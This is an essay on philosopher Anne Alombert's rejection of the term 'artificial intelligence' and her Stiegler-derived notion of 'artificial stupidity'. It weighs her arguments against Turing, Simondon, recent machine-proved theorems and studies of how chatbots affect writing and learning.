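# Anne Alombert's rejection of the term "artificial intelligence" and her idea of artificial stupidity

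## Who Anne Alombert is and the ideas she inherited

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher of technology who teaches at Université Paris 8. She argues that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for machines that calculate. She calls the danger they pose *bêtise artificielle*, or artificial stupidity, by which she means the loss of mental capacities and shared meaning that people suffer when they hand over speaking and writing to automatic systems. This danger has nothing to do with any mind the machines might acquire, and on her view the machines themselves are neither stupid nor clever. Much of her vocabulary comes from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, with whom she worked for seven years, and through him from Jacques Derrida and Plato.

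### Career and books

Alombert studied at the École normale supérieure de Lyon and wrote her doctoral thesis at Université Paris Nanterre under François-David Sebbah. The thesis examined how two French philosophers of the 1960s, Derrida and Gilbert Simondon, understood the relation between human beings and technics. Derrida founded deconstruction, a way of reading that examines the oppositions a text depends on, such as speech and writing. Simondon wrote about how machines come into being and develop, and had already argued against the idea of the robot as a second man. According to the summary of Alombert's book on the two philosophers, *Penser l'humain et la technique* (2023), no one had studied them together before.

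Stiegler (1952–2020) came to philosophy during five years in prison. His main work, *La Technique et le Temps*, is about how the technical supports of memory, from cave paintings to digital industry, change minds and societies. Alombert took part in his projects from 2013 until 2020, according to the Presses universitaires de France notice for *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025), her introduction to his thought. These projects included a research programme in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris, and the Internation collective, with which she and Stiegler wrote *Bifurquer* (2020), a book addressed to António Guterres and Greta Thunberg.

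In February 2021 she joined the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the French government on digital policy. At the time she was teaching at the Université catholique de Lille, in a chair on ethics, technology and transhumanism. The statement she gave the Conseil national du numérique (2021) for its press file is friendlier to technology than the title of her later book would suggest. Digital change carries risks of automation and disruption, she wrote, but it can lead to new collective practices if people think about it and steer it. She held the seat until 2025. Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert*, the staff page with her publications, also puts her on the scientific committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and gives these dates for her books:

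- *Bifurquer. Il n'y a pas d'alternatives* (2020), with Stiegler and the Internation collective
- *Penser l'humain et la technique* (2023), on Derrida and Simondon
- *Schizophrénie numérique* (2023)
- *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (2024), on the economy and digital technology, with Gaël Giraud
- *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025)
- *De la bêtise artificielle. Pour une politique des technologies numériques* (2025)

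She has also edited several collections. The one closest to this subject is *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, edited with Alban Leveau-Vallier and Baptiste Loreaux and published by Les presses du réel in January 2026.

### The king's objection to writing

Alombert holds that philosophy began with the question of what a technique does to people's minds. She credits this idea to Stiegler in the conversation she published with Verdier and Lemoine as *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026). She often returns to the Egyptian story about the origin of writing that Socrates tells near the end of the *Phaedrus*, which Plato wrote while alphabetic writing was still spreading through Greek society.

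Alombert gives her fullest retelling of the story of Theuth and Thamous in a February 2025 essay, *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*. The god Theuth, who has invented writing along with calculation, geometry and astronomy, tells Thamous, king of Egypt, that writing is a remedy for memory and will make people better educated. Alombert fills in his reasons. Living memory is inexact, tends to drop whatever is disagreeable, and disappears when its owner dies, whereas a written text outlasts its writer and holds far more. Thamous, who has no stake in the invention, considers its effects on his subjects. If they rely on written texts to remember things, they will stop exercising their own memory and will recite things they have never understood. In Alombert's paraphrase, he concludes that writing will produce "la bêtise et l'oubli" (stupidity and forgetting).

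She draws three dangers from the story. The first is that people lose the capacity to remember. The second is that culture goes sterile, because mechanical repetition leaves out the interpretation by which people slightly change what they recall for themselves. The third is that power goes to the sophists, paid teachers of rhetoric who learn speeches by heart, can defend a thesis or its opposite, and sell persuasion.

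The king directly states only the worry about memory. His warning that readers will seem wise without being so can be linked to the sophists, since the dialogue as a whole is about rhetoric. The sterility of culture is harder to derive from his speech, and it is also the least convincing worry today. It would be odd to say that culture stopped evolving during the two and a half thousand years of written science and literature since Plato. But Alombert doesn't need the king to have been right. She uses the story to describe a technique that both strengthens and threatens knowledge, so Theuth's case for writing matters as much as Thamous's objections.

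She and the essayist Philippe Lemoine, one of her partners in the 2026 conversation, agree that time limits the parallel. Lemoine says Socrates voiced his doubts about writing almost three thousand years after its invention. The gap is still about four centuries if counted from the Greek alphabet, which is the fairer comparison. Critics of generative AI have had only a few years to see how it is used, whereas Plato was judging a technique whose uses he could see around him.

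### Pharmakon

Theuth and Thamous disagree about writing, which Plato calls a *pharmakon*. The Greek word means a drug, and so both a remedy and a poison. A translator has to choose one sense, and using "remedy" in Theuth's speech hides the other from the reader.

Derrida based a long reading of the dialogue on this double meaning and included it in *Dissemination* (1972). According to Manche's critique of Stiegler's economics, *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (2021), Plato's German translator Friedrich Schleiermacher had earlier faulted the dialogue for merely condemning writing as sophistry. Derrida's attention to the word makes that criticism hard to defend, because on his reading the dialogue presents writing as both harmful and necessary. Writing depends on a material support, and Stiegler went on to treat every material support of memory as a pharmakon, from flint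 tools to smartphones.

Lemoine suggests to Alombert that a pharmakon heals or poisons according to the dose, so everything is a matter of proportion. Alombert makes a stronger claim in the 2025 essay, where she writes that there is no pure "augmentation", because whatever a technique adds to a human capacity it also takes away somewhere. This is hard to defend as a law about all techniques, since a short-sighted person does not obviously lose anything by wearing glasses. It is more plausible for techniques that do things people would otherwise have practised themselves, and those are the ones she writes about.

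### Organology

In *Pharmacologie et prolétarisation* (2014), Stiegler objects that Derrida treated writing as one instance of "the trace" in general and never examined what distinguishes one kind of trace from another, although he had announced a history of them. Those differences are essential for anyone who wants to compare what a printed page and a phone do to a reader.

Stiegler drew on the analysis of hearing a melody by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. A listener must retain the note that has just sounded to hear a melody rather than separate sounds. Husserl called this primary retention. Recalling the tune the next day is secondary retention, and it alters the next hearing because the listener now expects what is coming. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is memory stored in an object outside the body, such as a score or a recording, and he traced it back to the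 first flint tools. Tertiary retention lets people inherit a past they never lived through, and it influences what they notice and remember in the present.

He calls the study that follows from this general organology. Université Paris 8's profile of Alombert defines it as an approach that considers the relations between living organisms, technical organs and social organisations. Reading, for example, takes a brain that has learned to coordinate its areas for sight and hearing, a page or a screen, and a school or a family where somebody teaches it. None of these explains reading on its own, and a change in one affects the others.

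Alombert applies the idea to intelligence itself. In the 2026 conversation, she says that human memory depends on both the brain and the artefacts around it, so there has never been a purely human intelligence to contrast with a mechanical one. As evidence, she cites Maryanne Wolf, an American researcher on literacy and the brain, whose work she reads as showing that the move from print to screens changes the connections between neurons. This is to be expected, since learning anything changes those connections. She also says that the brain areas people stop using will become difficult to bring back into use, but that prediction of harm needs separate evidence.

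### Proletarianisation

Stiegler considered Socrates the first thinker of proletarianisation. In the 2014 article, he argues that what Socrates feared from writing in the hands of the sophists is a special case of what Marx saw happening to the factory worker, whose know-how passes into the machine. In both cases, a person loses knowledge to an object and does not regain it.

Suppose a wood turner makes table legs by hand. It took her years to learn how hard to press from the sound and feel of the chisel. The owner then installs a lathe that copies a template, and an attendant loads the wood and starts the motor. The legs are as good as before, perhaps more regular, but the attendant never has to learn turning, and once the last turner retires, nobody in the workshop can do it. In Manche's general description of this sequence, the worker no longer practises the skill, never acquires it, and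 comes to depend on the equipment.

In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler insists that knowledge can only form by being put outside the mind, in speech, writing or tools, so putting it into objects is not in itself the loss. A student who works through a geometry book takes back into the mind what Euclid once put into writing. Proletarianisation happens when people don't take the knowledge back in, which Stiegler calls "an exteriorization without return" in a phrase Manche quotes from his *Automatic Society*. We can therefore test any device by asking whether its users end up taking the knowledge back in, and different uses of the same device may well get different answers.

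Stiegler told the history in three stages, each adding to the one before. In the nineteenth century, machines absorbed *savoir-faire*, knowing how to make things. In the twentieth, television and consumer marketing wore away *savoir-vivre*, knowing how to live. In the twenty-first, digital systems are taking over theoretical knowledge, the ability to form concepts and to judge. His support for the last stage is thin, because he relies on "The End of Theory", a 2008 magazine article in which Chris Anderson announced that large quantities of data had made the scientific method obsolete. The article is evidence of what some people in the industry hoped for, but it doesn't show that scientists had lost theoretical knowledge. Stiegler also held that machines can take over analysis but never interpretation, because interpreting means deciding between possibilities that the stored traces leave open.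 Alombert kept this distinction, and much of her later argument depends on it.

Marxists have objected to Stiegler's whole scheme. For Marx, a proletarian is someone who owns no means of production and must sell labour to live, whereas for Stiegler it is anyone who has lost knowledge to a system. Manche points out that Stiegler's definition includes Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, on the ground that financial algorithms had made him redundant. Her larger objection is that Stiegler treats technology as the driver of history and gives profit a minor role. For instance, he dates the industrial revolution from the meeting of James Watt and the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton, and passes over the cheap labour that helped steam displace water power. This objection applies less to Alombert, whose 2025 essay blames the near-monopolies that own digital technologies, and their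 business models, more than the technologies. But she keeps Stiegler's definition of the proletarian, so she is also open to the criticism that it blurs the difference between a warehouse worker and a central banker.

### How a language model produces text

Alombert regards generative AI as a new kind of writing machine. In the 2025 essay, she explains that when someone asks ChatGPT a question, the software uses averages of past expressions to calculate the most probable sequences of signs that correspond to the question, much as a phone completes a message.

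A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "she poured the tea into the", *cup* might get 60 per cent, *pot* 10 per cent and *sea* a small fraction of one per cent. The program then draws one token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its operators can restrict the draw to the top token, to the *k* most likely tokens, or to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. When the draw includes more than one token, two runs on the same question can produce different answers, and the procedure doesn't search for the most probable sentence as a whole. The probabilities come from training. Engineers first run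 the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Later they have it write complete answers, which human raters or automatic checks score, for example on whether a program runs or a sum is right. They then adjust the numbers again to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After this training with rewards, a "probable" answer reflects what the developers chose to reward as well as what people have most often written. "Averages of past expressions" is therefore a loose description even of the first stage, where each probability depends on the particular text that comes before, and it fits the stage with rewards poorly.

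## Her case against the name "artificial intelligence", from 2021

Alombert does not accept that computing likely continuations of a text amounts to intelligence, and she has disputed the vocabulary since at least 2021. Her chapter "What Do We Call 'Thinking' in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Moral Machines?" appeared that year in Lindberg and Roine's collection *The Ethos of Digital Environments*. On her publication list at Université Paris 8, the title begins "What should we call", which suits her purpose better because she wants people to change the word. In June 2023, her piece in the newspaper *L'Humanité* was headlined "Il n'y a pas d'intelligence artificielle" (there is no artificial intelligence) and proposed "digital automata" instead. "La face cachée de l'intelligence artificielle" followed in 2024, with a subtitle about what thinking machines prevent us from thinking.

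In her February 2025 essay, Alombert treats the name as one case of a wider habit of attributing mental capacities to devices, as in "smart phones", "smart cities", "machine learning" and "conversational agents". She thinks this habit leads people to worry about the arrival of a digital mind when they are living through an industrial revolution that automates mental work, as earlier ones automated manual work. Her argument against the name has four largely independent steps, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

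### The robot as a double of man

Simondon published *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* in 1958, three years after John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". Alombert (2024) included the most relevant passage among the extracts she chose for her students in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*. Simondon writes there that a man who wants to dominate others calls up the android machine, then abdicates before it and hands over his humanity. The man dreams of a machine that can think, will and live, so that he can stay behind it, safe and free of any feeling of weakness. Simondon argues that this robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being.

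In the 2025 essay, Alombert quotes Simondon's phrase for this picture of the machine, the "mythical representation of the robot". The picture gives machines a soul and a separate existence, although people design, build and use them. That description fits the transhumanist Raymond Kurzweil, whom she cites and who published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, but it doesn't fit many other users of the term "artificial intelligence" well. For example, the mathematician Cédric Villani still talks about AI, though he insists in Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, a July 2026 interview, that a program wants nothing and seeks nothing.

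Since 1958, "autonomous" has also acquired a more modest meaning. It can describe a program that carries out a long task without anybody choosing each action. Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, the other mathematician in the interview, describes agents that launch tasks, change files and operate other software. People still make and start these agents, so Simondon was right to deny machines a separate existence, but autonomy in this modest sense is not a myth.

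### A research model turned into propaganda

Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of biology and medicine who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, attacked the phrase in a 1980 lecture, "Le cerveau et la pensée" (the brain and thought). Alombert quotes the lecture in the 2025 essay. Canguilhem accepted that scientists may treat the brain as if it were a computer when this helps them form hypotheses. He objected that "artificial brain", "conscious machine" and "artificial intelligence" had passed from research into advertising. In his view, a scientific model had become a "machine de propagande idéologique" (machine of ideological propaganda) that hid decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

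Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the clerk says the AI gave the applicant a low score. Somebody at the bank chose the data and the cut-off, and the applicant could argue with that person if she knew who it was. Canguilhem's charge is a good one in cases like this, but a different noun would not solve the problem, because "the algorithm refused" hides that person equally well. Alombert's substitute may even be worse, because *automaton* comes from a Greek word for something that acts by itself.

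The word "intelligence" might still make people more willing to defer to the machine than "algorithm" would, but someone would have to compare the two wordings to find out. Alban Leveau-Vallier, her co-editor on *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, addresses the "symbolic efficacy" of the name in the book's first chapter, according to the table of contents from EUR ArTeC (2026).

### The calculator and the imitation game

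In the 2026 conversation, Alombert borrows an example from Simondon. People do not calculate as calculators do, since they are not electronic and do not use the same number system. To multiply 12 by 13, a person might add 120 and 36. A binary circuit can add 12, 48 and 96, because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8. Both get 156, and no one could tell from the answer alone how they reached it. Alombert applies this to language. A program may produce the same sentences as a person through a quite different process, so she considers it an abuse of language to say that the program "speaks".

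Her inference is sound, but two different operations can still be of the same kind. The person and the circuit both multiply, though they do it in different ways. To show that a language model does not think, Alombert needs to name something essential to thinking that the model lacks. She proposes interpretation, which Stiegler had already said machines cannot do. She says that generative systems can now produce text that at least looks symbolic without any interpretation.

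People who judge machines by their results usually cite Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Alombert emphasises that the computer imitates a man who is himself pretending to be a woman, which makes it a simulation of a simulation. She concludes that Turing was predicting machines that could deceive, and that he never said they would think in the ordinary sense.

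Deception is part of the game, but this reading leaves out much of the paper. Turing later restates the game with a man in the woman's place, so the pretence about sex drops out. Several years before Simondon, he also raises Simondon's objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He calls the objection strong, but replies that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. He expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. Alombert is resisting this change in usage, so it is hard to claim Turing's support for her position.

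### No intelligence without tools

Alombert's last objection is to the word "artificial". She thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" implies that human and machine intelligence are separate and in competition. In *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »* (July 2025), she repeated Stiegler's organological view that no individual mind is possible without artificial supports for memory. In 2026 she concluded from this that intelligence "a toujours déjà été artificielle" (has always already been artificial), from flint tools to ChatGPT, so comparing human with artificial intelligence means comparing two things that have never existed apart.

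This does not follow, because things that depend on each other can still be compared. Lungs are useless without air, but a doctor can compare them with a ventilator. An examiner can set the same exam for a program and for a student with a pencil. Alombert's point does show that the student's mark is partly due to the pencil, the notation and years of teaching, so a fair comparison should specify which tools each side had. Her point is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 headline. If all intelligence is artificial, then the phrase "artificial intelligence" is redundant, and it would be odd to say that there is no such thing.

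In the calculator example, Alombert compares a human operation with a mechanical one and finds that they differ, but now she says that human and artificial intelligence cannot be separated. I think the two claims are compatible if the first is about operations and the second is about the whole ability. A carpenter's arm and a hammer move differently, and neither can drive a nail alone. Similarly, intelligence would belong to people together with their tools, and a program would be one part of this whole, working differently from a brain.

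But this solution means that Alombert can no longer argue that a program isn't intelligent because it lacks something the brain has, since the brain alone would not be intelligent either. Yet in the same conversation she says that only humans can break with automatic behaviour and create something new and improbable, through acts of interpretation and decision that cannot be automated. This ability looks like a purely human intelligence, even though she doesn't call it that.

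In *IAs, pour des Intelligences Alien(ée)s*, the artist Grégory Chatonsky criticizes two camps for assuming that they already know what human intelligence is. One expects AI to increase our intelligence, and the other defends human intelligence like a fortress besieged by calculation and money. He does not name Alombert, and she only half fits the second camp, since she shares his view that intelligence consists in relations. But she assumes that she knows in advance what calculation will never do.

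Chatonsky also builds on Stiegler, adding a fourth kind of retention to Stiegler's three, but he keeps the word "intelligence". He writes "IAs" in the plural and allows that a machine might be intelligent in a completely different sense from a human being. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a relation can therefore accept the name or reject it.

### A label for tasks

Most of these objections don't apply to people who use "AI" only as a label for certain tasks. When Villani was working on his 2018 report on AI for the French president, he proposed using the term for any electronic technique that automates a task "one would have thought reserved for humans". In the Regards interview he calls this a pseudo-definition, since it doesn't specify who "one" is. It also makes the label temporary, because a technique can lose it once it stops surprising people. But the definition doesn't imply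 that the machine has a mind or works in any particular way, so neither Simondon's robot nor his calculator counts against it.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, defined intelligence more specifically in 1976. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* measures a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties of its environment. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes this passage and objects that it identifies intelligence with intelligent behaviour "without residue". The objection is fair if the definition is meant to capture the word's everyday meaning. As a technical definition, it is clear enough, and it lets people say that one system is more intelligent than another without settling what either experiences.

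Villani has since added the condition that the technique must attract "buzz". He means this seriously, and calls AI a political and social object as well as a scientific one. That brings him closer to Alombert, who responds to a purely functional definition by arguing that comparisons between humans and machines have political effects.

In the 2026 conversation, Alombert describes several problems with comparing machines to humans. The comparisons usually assume that a human being is a system that takes in data, calculates and produces an output. If people are only calculating machines, there seems to be no reason not to replace them, and trying to make machines as intelligent as humans can become a way of making humans as obedient as computers. Describing machines as persons also leads to campaigns for robot rights, when she thinks the people who will lose their jobs need protection first.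 And if we say that AI "learns" from digitised works, we may overlook the people who produced those works and should be paid.

The last example is the most convincing. Nobody owes an author money for having learned from a library book, so a company that calls training "learning" makes its own case sound familiar and harmless. The argument about replacement is weaker. Factory owners replaced weavers with power looms without calling the looms intelligent, and an employer who wants to cut staff today only needs to believe that the software is cheaper. Alombert offers no evidence that the name makes such decisions more common.

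Giving up the name would also have a drawback. The talk *Evolving Minds* argues against describing AI only as "statistical pattern-matching". Some pattern-matching is reliable because it tracks the structure of its subject, and some isn't, so people who want to explain the difference end up bringing back the connections that words like "reasoning" had supplied. "Computational automaton" has the same weakness. It covers both a pocket calculator and a system that can find an error in a proof, so readers can't tell from the term what to expect of either.

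### Can a machine invent anything?

Alombert's view that some human acts cannot be automated leads to a testable claim about language models. The summary of one of her videos in AgoraVox's *Non, notre esprit n'est pas un ordinateur* (2026) attributes the reasoning to Canguilhem: invention cannot be automated because it must bring something new in relation to the past. Alombert applies this to language models in the 2025 essay. She writes that they predict what is most likely from past data and so eliminate "toutes les singularités et les nouveautés" (everything singular and everything new), since original expressions are too rare in the data to count.

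In 2026 she illustrates the limits of prediction with people going to work. She can predict that 99 out of 100 will get up and go, but not that one particular man will stay at home because he had a nightmare or can no longer stand his boss. This is a good example of how statistics can miss an individual, but it has little bearing on what a program can generate. A text can be new even if every word in it was a likely choice given the words before, just as a proof can reach a surprising theorem through ordinary steps.

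The mathematics that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 provides a harder test. One of the clearest results concerns the Fourier transform, which calculates how strongly each of *N* frequencies is present in a series of *N* measurements, such as samples of a sound. Every output is a weighted sum of all the measurements, so the direct method takes about *N*² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform. It splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the results in about *N* operations. Since *N* can be halved only log *N* times (in base 2), the total is about *N* log *N*. For decades nobody knew whether the factor log *N* was necessary.

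On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that settles the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that each gate in such a circuit forms a weighted sum of two available values, and that a circuit's size is its number of gates. OpenAI proved that the smallest possible circuit has about *N*√(log *N*) gates, give or take a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of log *N*. With about a million measurements, log *N* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formula gives 4.7 million gates, compared with 21 million under the old formula.

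These figures leave out constant factors, so they describe how the amount of computation grows and do not imply that phones will get faster. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had already remarked that OpenAI's earlier algorithm, from October, beat the old method only "in some VERY theoretical sense". The theorem's practical value does not matter here. It establishes that circuits of about this size exist and that substantially smaller ones do not, a claim that covers every possible circuit, including those nobody has drawn. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it.

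In the June conversation, Alombert gives "un nouveau théorème de mathématiques" (a new mathematical theorem) as an example of novelty, along with new styles of painting and new philosophical concepts. She describes these as singular departures through which a culture develops. By that standard, OpenAI's result refutes the claim that systems trained on past data can produce nothing new. It also refutes the claim that invention cannot be automated, if invention means producing something new in relation to the past.

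Alombert could reply that the machine relied on existing mathematics, but so does every mathematician, and her 2025 essay defines invention as an original interpretation of the past. She could also say that the machine did not interpret anything, but then a genuinely new theorem does not require interpretation, and she has to give up the view that real novelty always results from it.

Another result from the same day bears on her idea that inventions depart from majority opinion. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that contradicts an old conjecture. The proof has been only partly machine-checked so far. According to the conjecture, multiplying two large matrices can take hardly longer than writing out their numbers. A system that could only repeat the most common view would have supported the conjecture.

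The theorem does not refute a narrower version of Alombert's claim. People had defined the Fourier transform, chosen linear circuits as a way to measure how much computation it requires, and decided that the question was worth answering. They also had a strict test for a correct answer. The theorem therefore does not show whether a machine can decide which questions matter or start a style of painting that others will want to follow. It also does not show that the machine reached its proof as a mathematician would have, so it does not refute Simondon's point about the calculator. And a system that proves new theorems could still make ordinary writing more uniform if millions of people let it write for them.

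## "Artificial stupidity": from Stiegler's concept to the 2025 book

Alombert uses the term *bêtise artificielle* for what may happen to those millions of people. *Bêtise* is an everyday French word for both stupidity and a stupid act or remark. She took the phrase from Stiegler, who wrote a good deal about stupidity in the decade before ChatGPT.

### Stiegler on stupidity

Stiegler's main book on the subject is *États de choc* (2012), subtitled *Bêtise et savoir au XXIe siècle* (stupidity and knowledge in the twenty-first century). It opposes stupidity to knowledge, which Stiegler distinguishes from information. In *States of Shock by Bernard Stiegler*, a review of the English translation, Benson illustrates the distinction with Pythagoras's theorem. A builder who has memorised the theorem can use it on site, but he lacks what Stiegler calls knowledge. A pupil who can rebuild the proof has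 that knowledge, because she also understands why the theorem must hold. A society can therefore accumulate information while its members become more stupid. Stiegler put much of the blame on governments that let the market decide every question, including what universities are for.

In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler describes a "systemic stupidity". He thinks every major technical change stupefies people for a while because it upsets the rules and habits they relied on. Digital networks make the condition permanent, because automatic systems act before anyone has time to deliberate. He compares this with the "functional stupidity" that the management researchers Mats Alvesson and André Spicer found in organisations, where work runs smoothly partly because staff don't ask for reasons.

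The phrase "artificial stupidity" appears in a lecture that Stiegler (2023) gave in Shanghai in November 2018. He argues that an animal can die when its intelligence fails, but cannot commit an act of stupidity. Stupidity becomes possible only when intelligence depends on artefacts, since an artefact that supports knowledge can also replace it. He defines artificial stupidity as whatever keeps "accelerating entropy instead of deferring it" by destroying knowledge. In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Stiegler extends the word to the loss of diversity in nature and culture, but gives no way to measure entropy in that sense. His examples are also very mixed, including overloaded attention, trading software, and a program from the Paris music institute IRCAM that produced a Mozart aria with every note exactly right but was unbearable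 to hear. The music program does not clearly fit his definition, because it did not obviously destroy anyone's knowledge.

Others have used the term "artificial stupidity" differently. Lushetich (2022), in *Stupidity*, reports that the musician Brian Eno uses it for a composing system's ability to do something its programmer didn't intend. She herself applies it to badly designed online forms and to automatic loan refusals that nobody can appeal against. Both uses describe how a system behaves, whereas Alombert's describes what happens to the people who use one.

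### From the article to the book

Alombert published "Panser la bêtise artificielle" in the journal *Appareil* in 2023. The title puns on *panser*, to dress a wound, and *penser*, to think, which sound the same in French. Stiegler had already used the pun in the title of *Qu'appelle-t-on panser ?* (2018). Alombert uses it to signal that she wants to treat artificial stupidity as well as understand it. The subtitle, as listed by Université Paris 8, describes the article as an organology and pharmacology of "computational automata", the term she uses instead of "artificial intelligence".

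The 2025 book is more moderate than its title. In sentences from it that Lemoine reads to her in the June 2026 conversation, Alombert warns that the real danger is the elimination of "singularités idiomatiques", people's distinctive ways of expressing themselves, and not the technological singularity. She also denies that artificial stupidity is a necessary consequence of algorithms and blames the near-monopolies that have taken them over. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle*, publicity for a November 2025 talk, is blunter. It states that artificial intelligence does not exist and that artificial stupidity characterises our age.

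When Lemoine asked about the title, Alombert called it a little provocative and said she had never meant that AIs were stupid. She thinks asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. By *bêtise* she means that people lose some of their mental capacities and, above all, that machines produce insipid, meaningless content. She summed it up as "une perte collective de sens" (a collective loss of meaning), rather than a defect in any individual's intellect.

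Either half of this definition can be true without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. People might keep their ability to write and still have to search through large amounts of generated text for anything worth reading, or they might go on publishing good texts that they could no longer write unaided.

The book's epigraph comes from Gilles Deleuze, who remarked in the 1980s that we are overrun with words and images, and that stupidity is never mute or blind. Deleuze was complaining about people who never stop expressing themselves, and wanted them to have enough silence to find something worth saying, whereas Alombert fears that people will stop expressing themselves. Both dislike the flood of empty talk, which Deleuze was already describing long before machines could add to it.

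### Letting a machine do the writing

In her February 2025 essay, Alombert argues that memory and imagination make each person's expression different, and that we exercise neither when we ask ChatGPT for the text. A woman writing a letter to a friend, for example, draws on her memories and imagines how he will read it. Han (2025), in *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert*, quotes a longer list of these abilities from her English essays, which adds synthesis and reflection. Alombert calls the result of not exercising these abilities the proletarianisation of expression, applying Stiegler's idea of lost skill to writing and speaking.

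Her main evidence is a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They asked 54 adults to write short essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tool. Over three sessions, the people without a tool showed the strongest connectivity, meaning coordinated activity between brain areas, and the ChatGPT users showed the weakest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. Eighteen people returned for a final session, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote without a tool and nine people who had written without one used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had written unaided all along.

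In her July 2025 article, Alombert describes these results as "atrophie cérébrale" and says that users deprived of the tool find it very hard to return to normal brain activity. She cites a summary in the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, but the experiment supports much less. Scalp electrodes record activity during a task and can't show that a brain has wasted away. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to write about brain damage. The crossover result also rests on nine people who were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already practised three times. The nine people's connectivity was between that group's levels in its first and third sessions, which suggests that they had missed practice rather than lost an ability. Missed practice is still a real loss, and it is how the attendant at the copying lathe ends up unable to turn wood. Alombert concedes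 in the article that generative AI is too recent for anyone to have much hindsight.

Labourdette (2026), in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, objects that the outcome depends on people's intentions in using the machine, not on the machine itself. Someone who delegates without thinking becomes less present, but someone else can become more so. Alombert answers in the 2026 conversation that how a system works matters too, not just how people use it. A trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), supports her. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version of the same model that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. In the exam, which they took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those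 who had used neither. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The researchers had assigned the tools at random, so differences in the pupils' intentions are unlikely to explain the results.

The exam was in mathematics, so the trial tests Alombert's claim about writing only indirectly. The result for the hint-giving version also counts against any general rule that practising with AI weakens people. But it does not support the promise that an AI tutor will make pupils better, since pupils who used that version did no better in the exam than classmates who had practised without an AI tutor.

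### Predictions that people follow

Lemoine asks Alombert how guessing that "chose" will follow "ce n'est pas la même" differs from forecasting thunder after a hot day. She replies that forecasters don't cause the storm. When a phone suggests the next word, the writer can make the prediction come true by accepting it. Suppose 60 per cent of people would end an email with "best regards" without any suggestions. If their phones offer everyone that ending and a quarter of the other 40 per cent accept it, the share rises to 70 per cent. A program trained on those emails will then suggest the phrase even more readily.

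For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. The AI suggestions tended towards pizza and Christmas, and with them switched on, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans.

Alombert's explanation, that prediction itself pushes out whatever is rare, is less well supported than the effect. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays written with two related models. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had also been trained on human ratings. Only the second made different people's essays significantly more alike, and the passages that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before.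 This result fits better with Alombert's other claim, that the harm comes from how companies develop these systems.

Switching to a competitor may not help much, though. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, most replies were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

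Alombert goes further and predicts that we will all end up thinking like ChatGPT. She relies on an article by the linguist Émile Benveniste, who argued that Aristotle's categories of thought follow the grammar of Greek. But Benveniste was writing about the structure of a language, such as whether it has a verb like "to be", not about fashionable words. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in academic videos began to say "delve" more often after ChatGPT came out. This shows that people pick up its vocabulary even in speech, but a lecturer who says "delve" may have the same ideas as before.

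### Text made from generated text

Alombert expects uniformity to increase as generated text spreads online. Companies will collect this text and train new models on it, so the models will calculate probabilities from content that was already probable. Lemoine compares this to ploughing and harvesting a field until nothing will grow.

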